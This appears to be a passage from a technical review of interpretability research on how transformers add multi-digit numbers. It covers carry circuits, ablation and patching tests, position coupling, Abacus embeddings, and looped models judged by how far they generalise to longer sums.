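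Patching also showed that the model has already computed the carry from the tens by the time it writes the hundreds digit. It still classifies the tens pair again from the digits, and uses the stored carry only when the two results disagree. Quirke and colleagues think that the model learned the simple classification early in training, when it was enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction later.

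### The same parts in 27 models

Of the 46 models, 16 only add, 7 only subtract and 23 do both. They cover numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and most have two or three layers. Quirke and colleagues count 29 models as accurate, meaning they score above 99.99%, and all 29 work with numbers of 13 digits or fewer. The researchers found the same basic structure of sub-tasks in the 27 accurate models that can add.

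The models' accuracy is strong evidence of exact carrying only at the shortest lengths. Two five-digit models made no errors in a million sums each. If the sums were random, a window of four digits would have caused about 45 errors per million, so these models must handle even the longest chain that fits into five digits. Four six-digit models made two errors in total, while a window of five digits would have caused about 18. But a 13-digit model with a window of six digits would fail on only three or four random sums in a million, and the actual model failed on one. For the larger models, strong evidence of exact carrying has to come from their internals.

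To search so many models, Quirke and colleagues specified which digits a node for each sub-task should read, which answer digit it should affect, how complex a sum has to be before the node is needed, and how its outputs should cluster. A program then looked for nodes that met these specifications. This is a reasonable way to check for a known algorithm, but it finds only what the specifications describe. A model could contain all the specified parts and also use others, or combine the parts by some rule other than TriAdd.

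*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) breaks five-digit addition into sub-tasks that closely resemble those of Quirke and Barez. The agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than if another group had identified the sub-tasks independently.

### Keeping only the circuit

Ablating one node at a time shows which nodes are necessary. To test whether the circuit is also sufficient, Quirke and colleagues kept the nodes on their map and disabled all the others. In a five-digit addition model, the map contained 48 of 152 nodes. Keeping only these preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping random sets of 48 nodes preserved 0%.

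The figure fell to 0.62 under resample ablation, a harsher version that replaces each disabled node's output with its output on another sum. An average is fairly neutral, but an output from another sum gives the rest of the network specific, wrong information. The drop suggests that the map leaves out nodes with some influence on the answer, or that misleading signals disrupt the remaining nodes.

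Neither figure is much evidence about long carry chains. On random five-digit sums, a window of one gets 83% right and a window of two gets 98.7%, so a circuit that could no longer handle long chains could still score 0.94. Scoring the reduced model separately for each chain length would show whether the 48 nodes implement the exact rule or only the part of it that most sums require.

### Moving a carry from one sum to another

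Patching tests the carry more directly. If an experimenter copies the state that holds the resolved carry from 25743 + 14251 = 39994 into the run on 25743 + 14259 = 40002, the ten-thousands digit should fall from 4 to 3. As a control, copying the same state from 25743 + 14258 = 40001 should leave the 4 unchanged, because the units digit differs but the units still generate a carry.

Quirke and colleagues ran patching tests with matched controls of this kind on four models, one addition model and one mixed model at each of 6 and 8 digits. The results supported the view that the models compute and use SV, and showed that the carry reaches the output by several redundant routes.

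The result of such a test can depend on the choice of source sum. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* patched carries in a model that multiplies four-digit numbers. When the source had nearly the same column sum as the target, so that only the carry differed, the digit changed to the predicted value in 85% to 95% of cases. When the experimenters patched in an average over unmatched sources, the rate was about 10%, because the copied state changed the column sum as well as the carry. A poorly matched test could therefore miss a carry representation that the model uses.

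Quirke and colleagues also tested how the model adds the carry to the digit sum by gradually changing the carry signal from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The output stayed at one digit until the signal reached a threshold, then switched to the next. They found this in addition models of five sizes and in the mixed models, where the switch happens in the last feed-forward layer at the answer positions.

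A step like this would let the circuit work even when diffuse attention on longer inputs weakens the carry signal, as long as the signal stayed on the correct side of the threshold.

The tests don't show how the model computes the resolved carry. It could combine neighbouring pairs in stages, as the TriAdd notation suggests, or one head could attend directly to the nearest lower pair that doesn't sum to 9. Quirke and colleagues say they have not shown any single head selecting the digit that decides the carry. Both methods give the same answers at the training length, but on longer sums the number of layers would limit the first and diffuse attention would limit the second.

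### Differences between models and redundant heads

The accurate models perform the same sub-tasks, but the head that performs a given sub-task differs from model to model, and sometimes two heads share one. Some models also compute SC, which records only whether a digit pair generates a carry. SC is unnecessary for the exact rule because ST already includes that information.

Redundancy makes the maps incomplete. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the mapped nodes of a 6-digit mixed model, it still chose the right operation every time but got particular subtraction digits wrong. The missing nodes were last-layer heads that deliver the borrow, subtraction's counterpart of the carry. The map was built by ablating nodes one at a time, and removing any one of these heads had little effect, so the map left out their role at those digits.

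Restoring about ten of these nodes brought subtraction back to at least 0.94. Adding random nodes instead made little difference until there were about 80. When Quirke and colleagues patched the heads that deliver the borrow as a group, the answer digit changed every time, and it never changed in the matched control. Patching a single head had almost no effect. In an 8-digit mixed model, one head delivered the borrow alone, so the arrangement varies even within one family of models.

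For addition, the gap between the effect of removing one node and that of removing all the nodes of a sub-task widens as the digit count increases, so the maps of the larger models probably miss more. Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that the maps are less detailed for larger models, and that outside the four models studied in depth, their claim that the models share a skeleton is based on the automated search and ablations. The sufficiency and restoration results come from a single training run per model.

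### Exact at one length, untested at others

None of this work reports testing a model on sums with more digits than it had trained on. Quirke and Barez trained new models for 10 and 15 digits, and Quirke and colleagues trained at least one for every digit count from 5 to 15. The released models, collected in *QuantaMaths*, follow the same pattern. For example, the description of a subtraction model lists one digit count, 10, next to its layers and heads.

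The finding that one algorithm works from 5 to 13 digits shows that training this architecture on these data repeatedly produces the same set of sub-tasks. A model trained on five-digit numbers may still fail to add six-digit numbers without further training. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), a carrying circuit learned on three-digit sums extended to longer ones only after the model had seen some longer examples.

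The circuit's layout gives some reason to expect failure on longer numbers. In a 6-digit model, the heads that compute SA follow a regular pattern, with each answer digit using the same two heads one token later than the digit before. The ST nodes have no such pattern. Quirke and colleagues describe the order of these nodes as semi-random, and the model computes one pair's ST value twice. The SA pattern might continue for another digit, but the ST layout doesn't indicate which head should classify a new pair, or at which token.

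Adding digits also shifts the token positions. In a five-digit sum without a sign token, the ninth token is the hundreds digit of the second number, and the reconstructed circuit classifies the hundreds pair there. In a six-digit sum, the ninth token is the ten-thousands digit. A head that finds digits by absolute position would then compute the right function on the wrong pair. Because this error would come from finding the wrong digits, it would not show whether TriAdd itself can be extended.

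The number of nodes in use rises from between 22 and 30 in five-digit models to 66 at 13 digits and 93 at 15, counting a head once for each token where it is useful. That is roughly four to six nodes per digit throughout. The increase is less informative than it looks, because a fixed rule that the model applied once at each position would also produce it.

The timing of carry resolution is harder to interpret. In the algorithm Quirke and colleagues describe, the model has resolved all the carries by the equals sign. But they could decode a resolved carry with linear probes only around the point where the model uses it for an answer digit, with a delay of two tokens in 5-digit and 6-digit models and three in 8-digit models. The models may store the unresolved ST values and combine them only when needed, or they may resolve the carries earlier but represent them in a form that linear probes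 can't decode.

The delay may grow because the carry moves along the chain in stages. In that case, a circuit trained on six digits may not have its carry ready in time on a longer sum. Alternatively, the models may put off work until they need the result, and then the delay would not show how far they can carry. An increase of one token across three sizes is too little evidence to decide between these explanations. Comparing short and long chains within a single 8-digit model would be more useful, because the delay should depend on chain length only if the carry moves in stages.

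The probes also showed that the internal states for "carry" and "no carry" move closer together at 10 to 13 digits, which makes the source of the carry hard to read at those lengths. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the models represent carries at different places in one number-like code, which has less room for each place as the number of digits grows. They see this as compression, not a change of algorithm. If they are right, each model has fitted its code to its own digit count, and an extra digit would require a finer distinction than any the model has learned to make.

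The training data also leave the question of chain length open. Quirke and colleagues modified 60% of their training sums by changing one operand so that the digit pairs at a random subset of positions summed to 9. Without this change, a training run of about 2.5 million random 10-digit sums would probably contain no carry chain longer than seven positions. If each position had an even chance of being changed, the modified sums would include more than a thousand chains that span all ten positions.

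Unlike balanced carry sampling, this method doesn't force a generating pair below each run of 9s. About half the runs above the units therefore receive a carry, which is an advantage because a model can't succeed by always assuming a carry or always assuming none. But the models were also trained on chains of practically every length that fits their format, so they didn't need to extrapolate to get the longest ones right.

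An experiment could separate the effect of chain length from that of layout by training a 10-digit model on sums modified so that no run of 9s exceeds four, then testing it on runs of up to nine. Every token would stay in its usual position, so a failure would point to the carry rule. Success would show that the circuit can resolve longer chains than any in its training data, which no existing fixed-length result establishes.

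## Inside standard transformers that add longer numbers than they were trained on

Researchers have looked inside models that extrapolate much less than inside models trained for one digit count. One researcher traced a carrying circuit before and after extending it from three digits to six, and one group compared a small trained model's attention with a construction that provably adds. The papers on the other successful position encodings mostly measured accuracy. All the models below have a fixed number of layers and no loops.

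### A three-digit circuit extended to six digits

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers*, by Jorrit Kruthoff, divides carrying into four steps: add the digits at each place, check whether each sum reaches 10, find which places receive a carry, and add the carry. Kruthoff trained two-layer encoders on 30% of the 500,500 pairs of numbers whose sum is below 1,000. These models output all the answer digits in one pass, so they can't work out a carry from an answer digit they have already produced.

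In the first layer, attention brings together digits of the same place value. The layer's output separates pairs that sum to 10 or more from the rest and treats a sum of 9 as a special case. In the second layer, one head brings in information from the next lower place, and the last feed-forward layer adds the carry.

Ablation supports this division of labour. Without the second-layer head, every digit that should receive a carry stayed correct, but many others became exactly one too high, including 48% of hundreds digits and 69% of tens digits on sums with no carries. Without the last feed-forward layer, the hundreds digit was one too low 88% of the time when the units generated a carry and the tens passed it on, while accuracy on sums without carries stayed at or above 90% at each place. In one model, removing about 86 of that layer's 128 neurons stopped all carrying and left the other digits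 unaffected. Kruthoff found much the same circuit in a model for four-digit sums and in small models that generate one token at a time.

The training sums need only a small part of the carry rule. Their totals stay below 1,000, so the longest carry chain that affects the answer has two positions, and a window of two positions is enough to get every training sum right.

To test longer sums, Kruthoff trained a model on three-digit sums padded with zeros to six digits. It got about 20% of real six-digit sums right halfway through training and 2% at the end. At the halfway point, attention matched up the digits at all six places, although the top three had only contained zeros in training. The model used rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between positions, and that may be why the pattern spread to new places. Further training damaged the pattern at the top three places.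 The answer digits there were always 0 in training, so training did not require the model to keep adding at those places.

Two experiments extended the circuit. In one, Kruthoff trained a new model on the 150,150 three-digit training sums plus 100 random six-digit sums, and it got 93% of six-digit sums right. In the other, Kruthoff trained the padded model from the halfway point for another 50 passes over 500 six-digit sums. It then got 94% of six-digit sums and 97% of three-digit sums right.

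It isn't clear whether the extended models reused one carry mechanism or learned a second one for the new places. The small number of examples favors reuse, since a model could hardly learn addition from scratch with only 100 of the about 500 billion six-digit sums of this kind. The attention patterns in the extended models were also clearer versions of those in the padded three-digit model, so the parts that find and classify the digits were probably reused.

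The evidence about the carry step suggests the opposite. In the model trained with the 100 extra sums, removing the last feed-forward layer no longer stopped the carries. It lowered accuracy on most sums but did not affect the carries at the three new places, where a first-layer head mattered instead. In the padded model, the last feed-forward layer had no clear role in carrying at the halfway point either, so there may not have been a finished mechanism to reuse.

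Kruthoff also reports that the additional training changed the norm of the weights, a measure of their overall size, by only 0.2%. This is weak evidence that the model stayed the same, because the weights can change much more than their norm does. For example, a change at right angles to the original weights, and about 6% of their size, would raise the norm by only 0.2%.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the extended models can carry across more positions than three-digit sums require. A model with a window of two would get about 98.7% of random six-digit sums right, more than either extended model did. The 100 added sums probably included only one or two with a carry chain of three or more positions. Scoring the models separately by chain length would show whether they can carry that far.

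The method also worked much less well in models that write one token at a time, where 500 added sums raised six-digit accuracy only to 59% and accuracy on three-digit sums fell. It seems more likely that the models fitted the longer sums anew, reusing the parts that already aligned the digits, than that they already had a carry procedure that worked at any length.

### Giving matching digits the same position number

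Kruthoff's models had to learn which digits belong together. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, supplied that information through a learned absolute encoding. Instead of giving every token its own position number, position coupling gives digits of the same place value the same one. Here is 653 + 49 = 702, with zero padding and a reversed answer:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
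|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The starting number is random during training, so short sums also train the vectors that only long sums will need. The shared numbers do the same job as index hints, but they add no tokens, so the model doesn't have to write them.

The improvement is large. The table compares one-layer models that use position coupling with the six-layer models of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, which used index hints and FIRE:

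| Longest training sums | Longest accurate sums, index hints (best run) | Longest accurate sums, position coupling (median of eight runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 70 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 135 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 200 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits |

Cho and colleagues counted a length as accurate if median exact match was above 95%. These models could accept sums of at most 200 digits. In a larger experiment, a one-layer model trained on sums of up to 160 digits performed well at 500 digits.

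### A one-layer construction that adds exactly

Cho and colleagues also proved that one layer with two attention heads is enough to add two numbers of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d$ is the number of entries in each token's internal state and must be at least 21. With 33 entries, for example, the limit is 254 digits.

The proof specifies the weights. In each token's state, 17 entries hold the digit, some markers and space for results. The rest hold two position codes, one for the token's own position number and one for the next higher number. Each code is a list of $P$ entries, each +1 or −1, so there are $2^P$ codes. Adding $n$-digit numbers takes $n+2$ codes: one for each digit position, one for the answer's extra leading digit, and one shared by the plus and equals signs. The number of available codes therefore limits how long the numbers can be. The length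 of the carry chain doesn't affect this limit.

Suppose the model has written the 2 and the 0 of the reversed answer to 653 + 049 and now needs the hundreds digit. It works from the 0, which has position number 7:

1. The first head prepares the sum. It compares the 0's own position code with the "next number" codes of the other tokens, which picks out the tokens numbered 6. These are the hundreds digits, 6 and 0, and the head adds them to get 6.
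2. The second head gathers the evidence for the carry. It compares own codes with own codes, which picks out the tokens numbered 7. These are the tens digits, 5 and 4, and the 0 just written, and the head adds them to get 9.
3. The feed-forward layer works out the carry from the second result and adds it to the first.

If $a$ and $b$ are the operand digits at the previous place, $o$ is the answer digit there, $c$ is the carry that came in and $c'$ is the carry that goes out, then

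$$a+b-o = 10c' - c.$$

The left side is 9 or 10 when a carry goes out, and 0 or −1 when none does. The second head supplies $a+b+o$, and subtracting $2o$ gives the left side. In the example, the left side is 9, so a carry goes out and the hundreds digit is 6 + 1 = 7. This rule is the reversed-format rule in a different algebraic form.

Attention computes weighted averages, not sums, so the construction multiplies the averages by fixed factors to recover the sums. This works because almost every answer digit has the same number of matching tokens. The weight on all other tokens must also be negligible, so the proof requires matching tokens to score at least $\ln N + 6$ higher than the others in an input of $N$ tokens, or about 12.4 higher for a 200-digit sum. This gap grows with $N$, so the diffuse attention described earlier ends the proof's guarantee at some length for any fixed set of weights.

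### How a trained model compares with the construction

Cho and colleagues examined a one-layer, two-head model trained on sums of up to five digits. They averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the two operand digits at the place the model was about to write, and the other to the three digits at the place it had just written. This closely matches the construction, and they conclude that the model learned two separate tasks, adding without carries and predicting carries.

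Because the maps average over all kinds of sums, they don't show which carries the model gets right. They also can't show what the feed-forward layer does with the digits it receives. A model with a window of one would attend to the same four operand digits and could ignore the written digit.

However, a one-layer model has few other ways to carry. Where its heads attend depends only on individual tokens and their positions. It can't depend on whether a pair of digits sums to 9, so the heads can't locate the pair that decides a carry. If the model receives only the five digits in the maps, it can follow a chain only by using the written digit.

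Accuracy on long sums also makes the fixed-window explanation less likely. The one-layer models reached 95% at 200 digits. To match that, a window would have to cover at least four lower pairs, and a single attention layer would have to read all eight digits and keep track of each one's place. The small models also did worse without reversal, slightly so even at training lengths, which is expected if they depend on the digit just written.

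This makes the reversed-format rule the most likely explanation for the one-layer models. The argument is indirect, because the attention maps come from a two-head model trained on five-digit sums, while the models that reached 200 digits had four heads. The overwriting test described earlier would be more direct. If the 0 in the example were replaced with a 9, a model that uses the rule should write 6 next instead of 7.

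The argument from depth doesn't apply to larger models, because their later layers could compare whole digit pairs. Median accuracy on long sums was slightly lower with six layers than with one to five. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper models learned shortcuts that work only at training lengths, but their best six-layer runs were also nearly perfect at 200 digits.

### Abacus embeddings

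McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, developed nearly the same method at about the same time. Their Abacus embeddings number the digits within each operand and the answer, again from a random starting point. The researchers reverse the operands as well as the answer and don't pad numbers to equal length.

Standard 16-layer models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits averaged 92.9% accuracy when adding longer numbers, up to 100 digits. The looped models in the same paper did better. The averages cover three training runs.

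These scores, like those from other tests on random sums, provide very little evidence about long carry chains, because only about 150 of the roughly 960,000 sums that McLeish and colleagues tested beyond the training range should contain a chain of six or more positions. The paper examines intermediate results only in a looped model, so how the standard models add is unknown.

A second task in the paper isolates digit alignment by removing carries. The model receives two strings of zeros and ones that together contain a single 1, and has to write a string as long as the longer input, with the 1 in the same place. Abacus embeddings extrapolated further on this task than FIRE or no position encoding in every architecture tested. Most of the remaining errors were in length, with one zero too many or too few.

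### Good alignment with weak carrying

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, did test long chains. They trained encoders on sums of up to five digits and tested them on sums of up to 50. The models produce all the answer digits in one pass, in the usual order. Padding keeps the distance between matching digits constant, and a relative encoding lets the models apply the same pattern at every place.

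The models extrapolated well beyond five digits, although accuracy varied a lot between training checkpoints. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose the checkpoint using a small set of longer sums, so the selection depended partly on performance beyond the training length. Accuracy fell abruptly at 50 digits. They attribute the drop to missing padding, because every training sum had padding between the operands and a 50-digit sum has no room for any.

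The paper illustrates how a model might carry in parallel. First, every place adds its own pair. Then, in each round, every place that holds 10 or more keeps the last digit and passes 1 to the next place. For 555 + 446 the steps are:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair sums | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
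| After round 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The parallel procedure is exact, but it needs one round for each position in the longest carry chain, so a model that did one round per layer could handle only chains no longer than its number of layers. Sabbaghi and colleagues use the procedure to illustrate how addition could work; they did not extract it from a trained model's weights.

Their error analysis is more informative about what the models learned. Accuracy fell significantly as carry chains grew longer, but hardly changed with longer runs of consecutive carries, in which most digit pairs generate their own carry. A bounded window would produce this pattern. They also describe the models as learning a fixed list of relative positions to consult for each answer digit, which amounts to a window.

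The window doesn't seem to end abruptly at the longest training chain. Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained three models on 100,000 sums each, with no chain longer than five, and tested them on 40-digit sums. One model trained on uniformly random sums, one on equal numbers of sums at each chain length, and one on a half-and-half mixture. The last two saw more long chains and kept more of their accuracy on chains longer than five. The mixture worked best at most lengths. A strict window of five would not allow this improvement, which could reflect partial lookahead or a default that happened to suit the test.

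These encoders output all the digits at once, so they can't use the reversed-format rule, which a reversed model with coupled positions could use. This difference in answer format could explain a difference in carrying even if both models locate the digits equally well.

### What better alignment can explain

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, offer a theory of why shared position numbers help. They prove that an idealized version of attention generalizes to longer inputs under two main conditions. Each output must depend on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens, and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of one another. Position coupling can meet the second condition by giving distant but related tokens the same or nearby position numbers.

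Reversed addition fits this description well. Each new answer digit depends on at most five other digits, and with coupled positions, their position numbers differ by at most one. Both limits hold whether the sum has five digits or 200. In forward format, coupling would still line up the operands, but a carry could depend on any number of lower digit pairs, so the first condition would fail.

The theory's guarantee concerns average error. Golowich and colleagues allow for a model that has not learned the exact function and still makes mistakes on rare inputs. In random sums, those inputs would include long carry chains. The theory also assumes that the position of the relevant tokens doesn't depend on their contents. This is reasonable for the reversed rule, but not for a search for the nearest pair that doesn't sum to 9.

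At 200 digits, a model that found every digit and used a window of four would get about 99% of random sums right, so alignment can account for most of the progress from 100 digits to 200 without any change in how the models carry. Much also depends on finding the digits in sums without long carry chains. When Sabbaghi and colleagues tried to teach alignment to a model with absolute encodings by adding zeros to the ends of the training numbers, it failed on 10-digit sums. Most of its errors were in the units digit, which never receives a carry.

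## Looped transformers and whether each loop performs a carry step

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers again and again, so it can take more steps on longer sums. If $h^t$ is the internal state after $t$ loops and $e$ is the embedded input, then

$$h^{t+1} = F(h^t, e),$$

with the same weights in $F$ every time. Suppose one application of $F$ moves every carry up one place. Then about $n$ loops are enough for any $n$-digit sum, and the weights don't have to change with $n$. Looping doesn't solve the other problems of long sums, such as finding the right digits or keeping attention sharp.

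### A carry step that can be repeated

*ALTA* (2024) presents a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, and one of its programs shows that a suitable block exists. The compiled model adds two numbers in $N+2$ loops, where $N$ is the number of digits in the longer one. It got every sampled sum right, at lengths of 1 to 50 digits. The rules the program uses on sums of up to three digits are enough for sums of any length. But the weights came from a hand-written program, so the result is no evidence of what training would produce.

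RASP-L can't express such a program, because it forbids loops. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, added them in a restricted form. An n-RASP-L program repeats a single RASP-L step $P'$ for $T(n)$ rounds on an input of length $n$, with an optional RASP-L program before and after:

$$P = P_{\text{pre}} \circ (P')^{T(n)} \circ P_{\text{post}}.$$

Fan and colleagues wrote one for binary addition in forward format, without index hints, that takes $n+1$ rounds. Each round replaces the two numbers with two others that have the same total. One contains the sum at each place without carries, and the other contains the carries, moved up one place. For 001 + 111 = 1000, the rounds are:

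| | Sum without carries | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0001 | 0111 |
| After round 1 | 0110 | 0010 |
| After round 2 | 0100 | 0100 |
| After round 3 | 0000 | 1000 |
| After round 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

Attention can't send a carry back to the higher digits, so the program leaves the carries where they are and shifts the rest of the sum one token to the right. This lines up each carry with the next higher digit. After $n+1$ shifts, the result is also where the answer belongs.

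Each round updates all digit places at once, as in the parallel procedure that Sabbaghi and colleagues used as an illustration. The arithmetic takes one more round than the number of positions in the longest carry chain. For most random sums, that is far fewer than $n+1$ rounds, and the remaining rounds only move the answer into place.

### Binary addition with a known number of loops

Fan and colleagues trained looped models on random binary sums of 1 to 19 digits. One model repeated a three-layer block a variable number of times, with no position encoding, and received the original input again in every loop. It produced the whole answer after the last loop, so it couldn't read a carry from an answer digit it had already written. Its accuracy was still nearly perfect ten digits beyond the training limit, where a standard model 20 times as deep as the block failed. Another model, which looped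 exactly 20 times on every sum and wrote its answer one token at a time, did better than the standard model but worse than the variable-loop model.

The training data specified the number of loops. Fan and colleagues compared the model's output on an $n$-digit sum with the correct answer after exactly $n$ loops, and gave no feedback on the loops before. Since a 12-digit sum trains the block to finish in 12 loops and an 11-digit sum in 11, they expected the block to learn a step that it could reuse. (The program above needs $n+1$ rounds, so the trained models can't be following it exactly at one round per loop.)

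In the main tests, the models again ran for $n$ loops. Fan and colleagues also tried running many loops and keeping the answer with the highest model confidence, which doesn't require knowing $n$. For addition, this worked almost as well even when they applied it to each sum separately, because the model kept producing the same answer for some loops after reaching it.

This test includes more long carry chains than a decimal test of the same length would, because half of all binary digit pairs pass a carry on. A model with a window of five positions would get only about 82% of random 30-digit binary sums right, but one with a window of ten would get 99.5% right. The training run of about 6.4 million sums probably included chains of about 17 positions, and a model with a window wide enough for those would almost never fail this test. The results are therefore consistent with a repeated carry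 step, but they don't rule out a wide window, and the paper doesn't examine what the addition models compute in each loop.

### Later digits settled in later loops

In the workshop paper *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined the individual loops of one-layer models with two attention heads. The models add decimal numbers in reversed format, writing one digit at a time, and have no position encoding, index hints or padding to show which digits belong together.

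They also decide for themselves when to stop. After each loop, a small extra output gives the probability of stopping there. Training minimizes the expected error over all possible stopping times, with a mild penalty that favours short runs. In testing, the model stops once the accumulated probability reaches 0.2. Accuracy remained above 99% well past the training lengths:

| Longest training sums | Longest sums above 99% | Ratio |
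|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 13 digits | 1.3 |
| 20 digits | 34 digits | 1.7 |
| 40 digits | 72 digits | 1.8 |

The model trained on 20 digits settles later answer digits in later loops. At each place, the output layer usually can't produce the correct digit until a certain loop, after which that digit's probability rises sharply. The internal state at that place changes most around the same loop, and a linear probe can then identify the place from that state. The probability of stopping rises shortly afterwards. The loop number increases roughly linearly with the place, including beyond the training limit.

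Carrying probably isn't the reason for this pattern, even though the pattern is what one would expect from a model that works through the sum from the units up. Once a model has found the digits for the reversed-format lookup, it needs no more loops at the fiftieth place than at the fifth. But without position information, it may have to count along the operands to find those digits, and a count that advances by about one per loop would produce the same pattern.

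Two other results fit the idea that the extra loops go into finding digits. First, the model added numbers with long carries about as accurately as those with short carries or none until close to the length at which it failed, so long carries didn't limit it before then. Second, the looped models of McLeish and colleagues, which also wrote reversed answers, extrapolated to much longer sums with a fixed number of loops when Abacus embeddings aligned the digits. The two sets of models differ in other ways too.

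Ibrahimli and colleagues also trained a model without the stopping mechanism, which always ran 40 loops. It learned the training lengths but did much worse on sums of 21 to 30 digits, although 40 loops were enough to handle one place per loop. This result comes from a single run, and models that add vary a lot between seeds. Ibrahimli and colleagues describe their evidence as observational because they didn't intervene on the states. The overwriting test described earlier would show whether the model takes each carry from the last answer digit or computes it in the loops.

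### Why tests on late loops miss the difference

A researcher might try to find out whether loops perform separate steps by skipping one, or by checking whether successive loops do the same thing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, show that both tests can be useless. Suppose the state reaches a point $h^*$ that another loop leaves unchanged, so that

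$$F(h^*, e) = h^*.$$

From then on, skipping a loop makes no difference and each loop looks the same as the one before, whether the model reached that point through a shortcut in two loops or a serial procedure in thirty. Because the tests measure the end of the run and the procedures differ only at the beginning, the tests can't distinguish them.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 64 small looped models. Half the task was parity, which is saying at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The other half, the paper's only carrying task, was adding 1 to a number written from its least significant digit. The models differed in whether they received the input again in each loop, their position information, how the number of loops depended on length, and their random seed.

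All 64 models were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. Even among models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.95. Yet in all 50 models that solved enough of the longer examples to be tested, skipping one loop never changed a correct answer. Measures of similarity between successive loops had little or no relation to accuracy on longer inputs.

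Adding 1 is also an especially simple case of carrying. Only the units place can generate a carry, and a higher place receives it only if every lower digit is at its maximum. A model can check this in a single attention step by looking for a lower digit below the maximum. It can therefore succeed without passing a carry from place to place or working out which of several digit pairs determines the carry.

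### Convergence time

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues measure when each output settles. Let $\hat y_i^t$ be the output at position $i$ after loop $t$, and $T$ the last loop. The convergence time for an input of length $n$ is

$$\tau(n,i) = \min\{k : \hat y_i^t = \hat y_i^T \text{ for all } t \ge k\}.$$

They take the largest value over all positions, using only inputs that the model solves, and measure how it grows with $n$. A constant-depth shortcut gives a flat curve. A parallel scan, which combines neighbouring positions into ever larger blocks, gives a curve proportional to $\log n$. A serial procedure gives a straight line.

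The paper checks the method on models trained on a version of parity that reveals one more token in each loop, which forces serial processing. Their measured slope was exactly 1.00. Models with a fixed budget of 12 loops had slopes of about 0.4 over the short range they could solve. Models whose loops increased with length had slopes between 0.50 and 0.70, and these slopes were related to how well each seed extrapolated. The paper reports slopes for particular recipes only on parity, so they don't establish how the models that add 1 handle the carry.

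Applying the measure to ordinary addition needs some care. In parity, each output depends on every earlier input, but in a random sum, the longest carry chain grows only with $\log n$. The curve therefore depends on which sums the experimenter uses. For models that update each answer digit in place, the procedures should give:

| How the model carries | Random sums | Hard-carry sums |
|---|---|---|
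| Finds the deciding pair directly | Flat | Flat |
| Combines pairs in ever larger blocks | Almost flat | $\log n$ |
| Moves all carries up one place per loop | $\log n$ | Linear |
| Works through the places from the units up | Linear | Linear |

On random sums, a model that moves carries one place per loop could therefore be mistaken for one that uses a parallel scan. A model that computes each carry from a bounded window of digits would also show a flat convergence time on random sums, but it would get most hard-carry sums wrong, so its convergence time couldn't be measured on those. The test would be most informative if it used sums with carry chains of many lengths and plotted convergence time against chain length at a fixed number of digits.

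### The speed law

Most of the other experiments by Zhang and colleagues concern group products. Each input token stands for a way of rearranging a few objects, and at every position the model must give the combined rearrangement so far. $S_4$ is the group of all 24 rearrangements of four objects, and $A_5$ contains 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five. As with carrying, the model must update a state from one position to the next, but here no token makes the earlier ones irrelevant.

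Models that learned these tasks solved the positions in order, with a boundary between solved and unsolved positions that advanced by a constant number $v$ per loop. The speed depended on the number of loops allowed in training:

$$v \approx \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{train}}}.$$

| Loops in training | Speed the training required | Measured speed, $S_4$ | Measured speed, $A_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
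| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

The models learned to go only about as fast as they had to. This is surprising for $S_4$, because a model could in principle solve it with a shortcut of constant depth. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights, since earlier work found that standard transformers learn parallel scans on such tasks. In their comparison, models with the same number of parameters but separate weights for each layer extrapolated worse on $S_4$ and didn't learn $A_5$ at all.

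They also tested the boundary causally, by replacing the state at one position and loop with a state from another run. Changes at earlier positions did not affect positions the boundary had already passed, but the error spread to positions it had not yet reached. The dividing line between these two groups moved at the speed measured for the boundary.

Extra loops helped, as expected if the model follows a serial procedure. On sequences of 32 tokens, $S_4$ models trained with about 8 loops got 69% of positions right after 8 loops and 97% after 16. But accuracy fell to 78% after 48 loops, so running a model for too many loops can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

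The speed law may not apply to addition. On parity, the models advanced by at least 1 to 1.5 positions per loop even when training allowed plenty of time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little computation the operation takes, since attention can combine several bits at once. Combining carries is about as simple, with three labels for a digit pair instead of two for a bit, so a looped adder might also move a carry several places per loop. It might even avoid serial processing, because the digit pair that decides a carry is usually close by. The paper does not test the law on sums of two numbers.

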